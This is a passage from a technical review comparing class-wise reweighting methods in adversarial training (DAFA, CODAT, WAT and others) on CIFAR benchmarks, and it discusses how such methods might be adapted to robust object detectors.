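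DAFA computes the weights once, after 70 epochs of ordinary TRADES training, then multiplies both the loss on clean images and the budget by them. On CIFAR-10, the loss weights alone raised worst-class robust accuracy from 21.3% to 28.1%, the budgets alone raised it to 23.6%, and both together raised it to 30.5%. Giving hard classes larger budgets seems to conflict with the findings of Wei and colleagues, but the two results may be compatible because the DAFA experiments evaluate models from the last five epochs of training, when larger budgets can reduce overfitting.

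### Class Optimal Distribution Adversarial Training

Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, object that earlier methods choose their weights by rules of thumb. Their method, CODAT, looks for the weights that make the total loss as high as possible without straying too far from equal weights. The answer has a simple formula:

$$w_c=\frac{1}{K}\left(1+\sqrt{\eta}\;\frac{L_c-\bar L}{s}\right)$$

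Here $L_c$ is the current loss of class $c$ under attack, $\bar L$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the class losses, and $\eta$ limits how far the weights can move from equal. With losses of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5 for cats, dogs and cars, the mean is 1.33 and the standard deviation is 0.62. At $\eta=0.3$, the weights for the three classes are 53, 38 and 9 percent.

Training with these weights is equivalent to minimising $\bar L+\sqrt{\eta}\,s$, the average loss plus a penalty for uneven losses. This resembles a method by Ma and colleagues that, according to *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, controls the variance of the class errors. CODAT needs no held-out images because it computes the losses from each training batch.

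At $\eta=0.8$, the value used for a larger network, the formula gives a negative weight to any class with a loss more than 1.12 standard deviations below the mean. Training would then push the model to do worse on that class.

### How much of the gap closes

The *DAFA* and CODAT experiments both compare several methods on CIFAR-10, using the same type of network, a budget of 8 and similarly strong attacks. The table gives average robust accuracy, then worst-class robust accuracy.

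| Method | *DAFA* tests | Tests by Zhi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | – | 47.0 / 18.8 |
| TRADES | 49.8 / 21.3 | 49.5 / 24.5 |
| FRL | 44.7 / 25.8 | 46.1 / 26.4 |
| WAT | 46.3 / 28.6 | 46.8 / 30.9 |
| CFA | 50.8 / 27.6 | – |
| DAFA | 49.1 / 30.5 | – |
| CODAT | – | 46.6 / 32.3 |

DAFA cuts the gap between the average and the worst class by about a third, from 28.5 points to 18.5. CODAT halves the gap compared with plain adversarial training, from 28.2 points to 14.3. The worst-class score for TRADES differs by 3 points between the two sets of tests, so CODAT's 1.4-point lead over WAT could easily be due to chance.

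Closing more of the gap is not always desirable. Li and Liu also tested cost-sensitive learning, which Benz and colleagues had borrowed from work on imbalanced data. Under another strong attack, it reduced the spread from 16.4 points to 5.2, compared with 12.1 for WAT. But it also lowered the average from 50.4 to 41.6, and its worst class scored 31.3, lower than the 33.3 for WAT's worst class.

The methods improve the worst class very little when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, TRADES scored 1.3 percent on its worst class in the *DAFA* tests and DAFA scored 2.3 percent. Zhi and colleagues raised the worst class from 1 percent to 2 percent under AutoAttack. The test set has only 100 images per class, so each gain is about one image. COCO has 80 classes, so the methods may do little there too.

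### Does reweighting only move robustness around?

One objection is that these methods take robustness from strong classes and give it to weak ones. In the two-class model, this is unavoidable. The CIFAR-10 results mostly fit the objection, and in some the other classes lose more than the worst class gains. DAFA raised the worst class by 9.2 points and lowered the average by 0.75. Across ten classes, that is a net loss of 7.5 points, so the other nine lost about 17 in total. In the same tests, WAT raised the worst class by 7 points, while the other nine lost about 42 in total.

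Some redistribution, however, can barely lower average robust accuracy. Li and Liu trained models with TRADES, giving cats different weights. Increasing the weight from 5 to 15 percent of the total raised worst-class robust accuracy by 23.1 percent, presumably in relative terms, and lowered the average by only 0.09 percent. Increasing it to 25 percent lowered both. Taking weight mainly from similar classes, as DAFA does, should make the drop in the average even smaller. But dogs are also a weak class, so improving accuracy on cats by reducing it on dogs may be of little use to someone who needs to detect dogs.

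A method that improves the worst class without lowering the average would be a stronger reply. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* reports that two epochs of fine-tuning can make a robust classifier fair without reducing its overall accuracy. CFA raised both the average and the worst-class score in the *DAFA* tests, though parameter averaging may account for some of that. On a larger network, CODAT raised plain adversarial training's average from 47.5 to 50.2 and its worst-class score from 22.3 to 33.4. But TRADES averaged 52.2 on that network, so CODAT's gain in the average partly reflects a weak baseline.

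Redistribution may also be worthwhile in itself. Zhang and colleagues point out that attackers can deliberately target rare classes, and attackers can target difficult classes too. If an attacker can choose the class, the robustness of the weakest class matters more than the average. Whether a small loss on people is acceptable in exchange for a larger gain on cows depends on what the detector is for.

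Changing the labels instead of the weights might avoid the trade-off altogether. In *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) added entries to each training label that record how the image was altered, so the classifier learns to recognise the alteration as well as the object. They report that on ImageNet this raised robustness by 53.50 percent and reduced class imbalance, meaning uneven accuracy, by 5.73 percent. The first figure is the relative fall in error under a 40-step PGD attack, from 70.3 to 32.7 percent. The second is the relative fall in the standard deviation of class errors on clean images, from 17.8 points to 16.8. Under attack, the standard deviation fell by only 2.79 percent, from 15.8 to 15.3.

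The gain in robustness also needs to be tested with stronger attacks. The PGD attack raised the new classifier's error only 6 points above its clean-image error, whereas the attacks in the *DAFA* tests raised the error of TRADES by 32 points on the much easier CIFAR-10. The extra labels may have made the gradients less useful to the attacker, as happened with some of the rebalancing methods that Wu and colleagues tested.

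### What a detector version would need

All the results above come from classifiers, so what follows about detectors is inference. Reweighting would first require a robustness score for each class during training. Robust AP is the natural choice, but measuring it requires attacking held-out images. Holding out 300 images per class, as FRL does, would use two thirds of the 444 VOC training images that contain cows. Holding out a tenth of them instead would give a set with about 85 cows. If the detector found a quarter of those cows under attack, the estimated detection rate would have a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points.

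CODAT uses the training loss of each class, which takes almost no computation to obtain. But the loss on matched boxes does not count false detections, so a class could have a low loss and still have a low AP. Shah and colleagues offer a way to audit the robustness of each class without running attacks, but they designed it for classifiers.

Li, Chen and Hu found that robust detectors under attack confuse objects with background more often than with similar classes, so the program would also need to treat background separately. DAFA's formula would fail if it treated background as an ordinary class. Suppose attacked objects in each of the 20 VOC classes get an average background probability of 0.3, and background boxes get 0.95. Background would lose 0.285 to each class, and its weight would fall from 1 to −4.7. A safer design would calculate the weights from the object classes alone, keep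 the background weight fixed, and then check whether false detections increase.

Developers would then have to choose whether to apply the weights to the attack, the model update or both. As with frequency weights, the classifier results favour the update. DAFA gained three times as much from weighting the loss as from changing the attack budgets. But weights in the attack may matter more in a detector, because several classes can appear in the same image. The most informative experiment would train four detectors, with difficulty weights in the attack, in the update, in both and in neither.

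Finally, estimating the weights would require enough objects of each class. A CIFAR-10 batch of 128 images contains about 13 of each class. With 56 images per batch, the number Chen and colleagues used to measure training speed, about one VOC batch in five would contain no cows, and nearly nine in ten COCO batches would contain no toasters. A detector version of CODAT would therefore need to average each class's loss over many batches. WAT already sums losses over epochs, which smooths out some of the noise. But if a class stays weak because its objects are tiny, its total keeps growing, and training could keep increasing its weight without making the class more robust.
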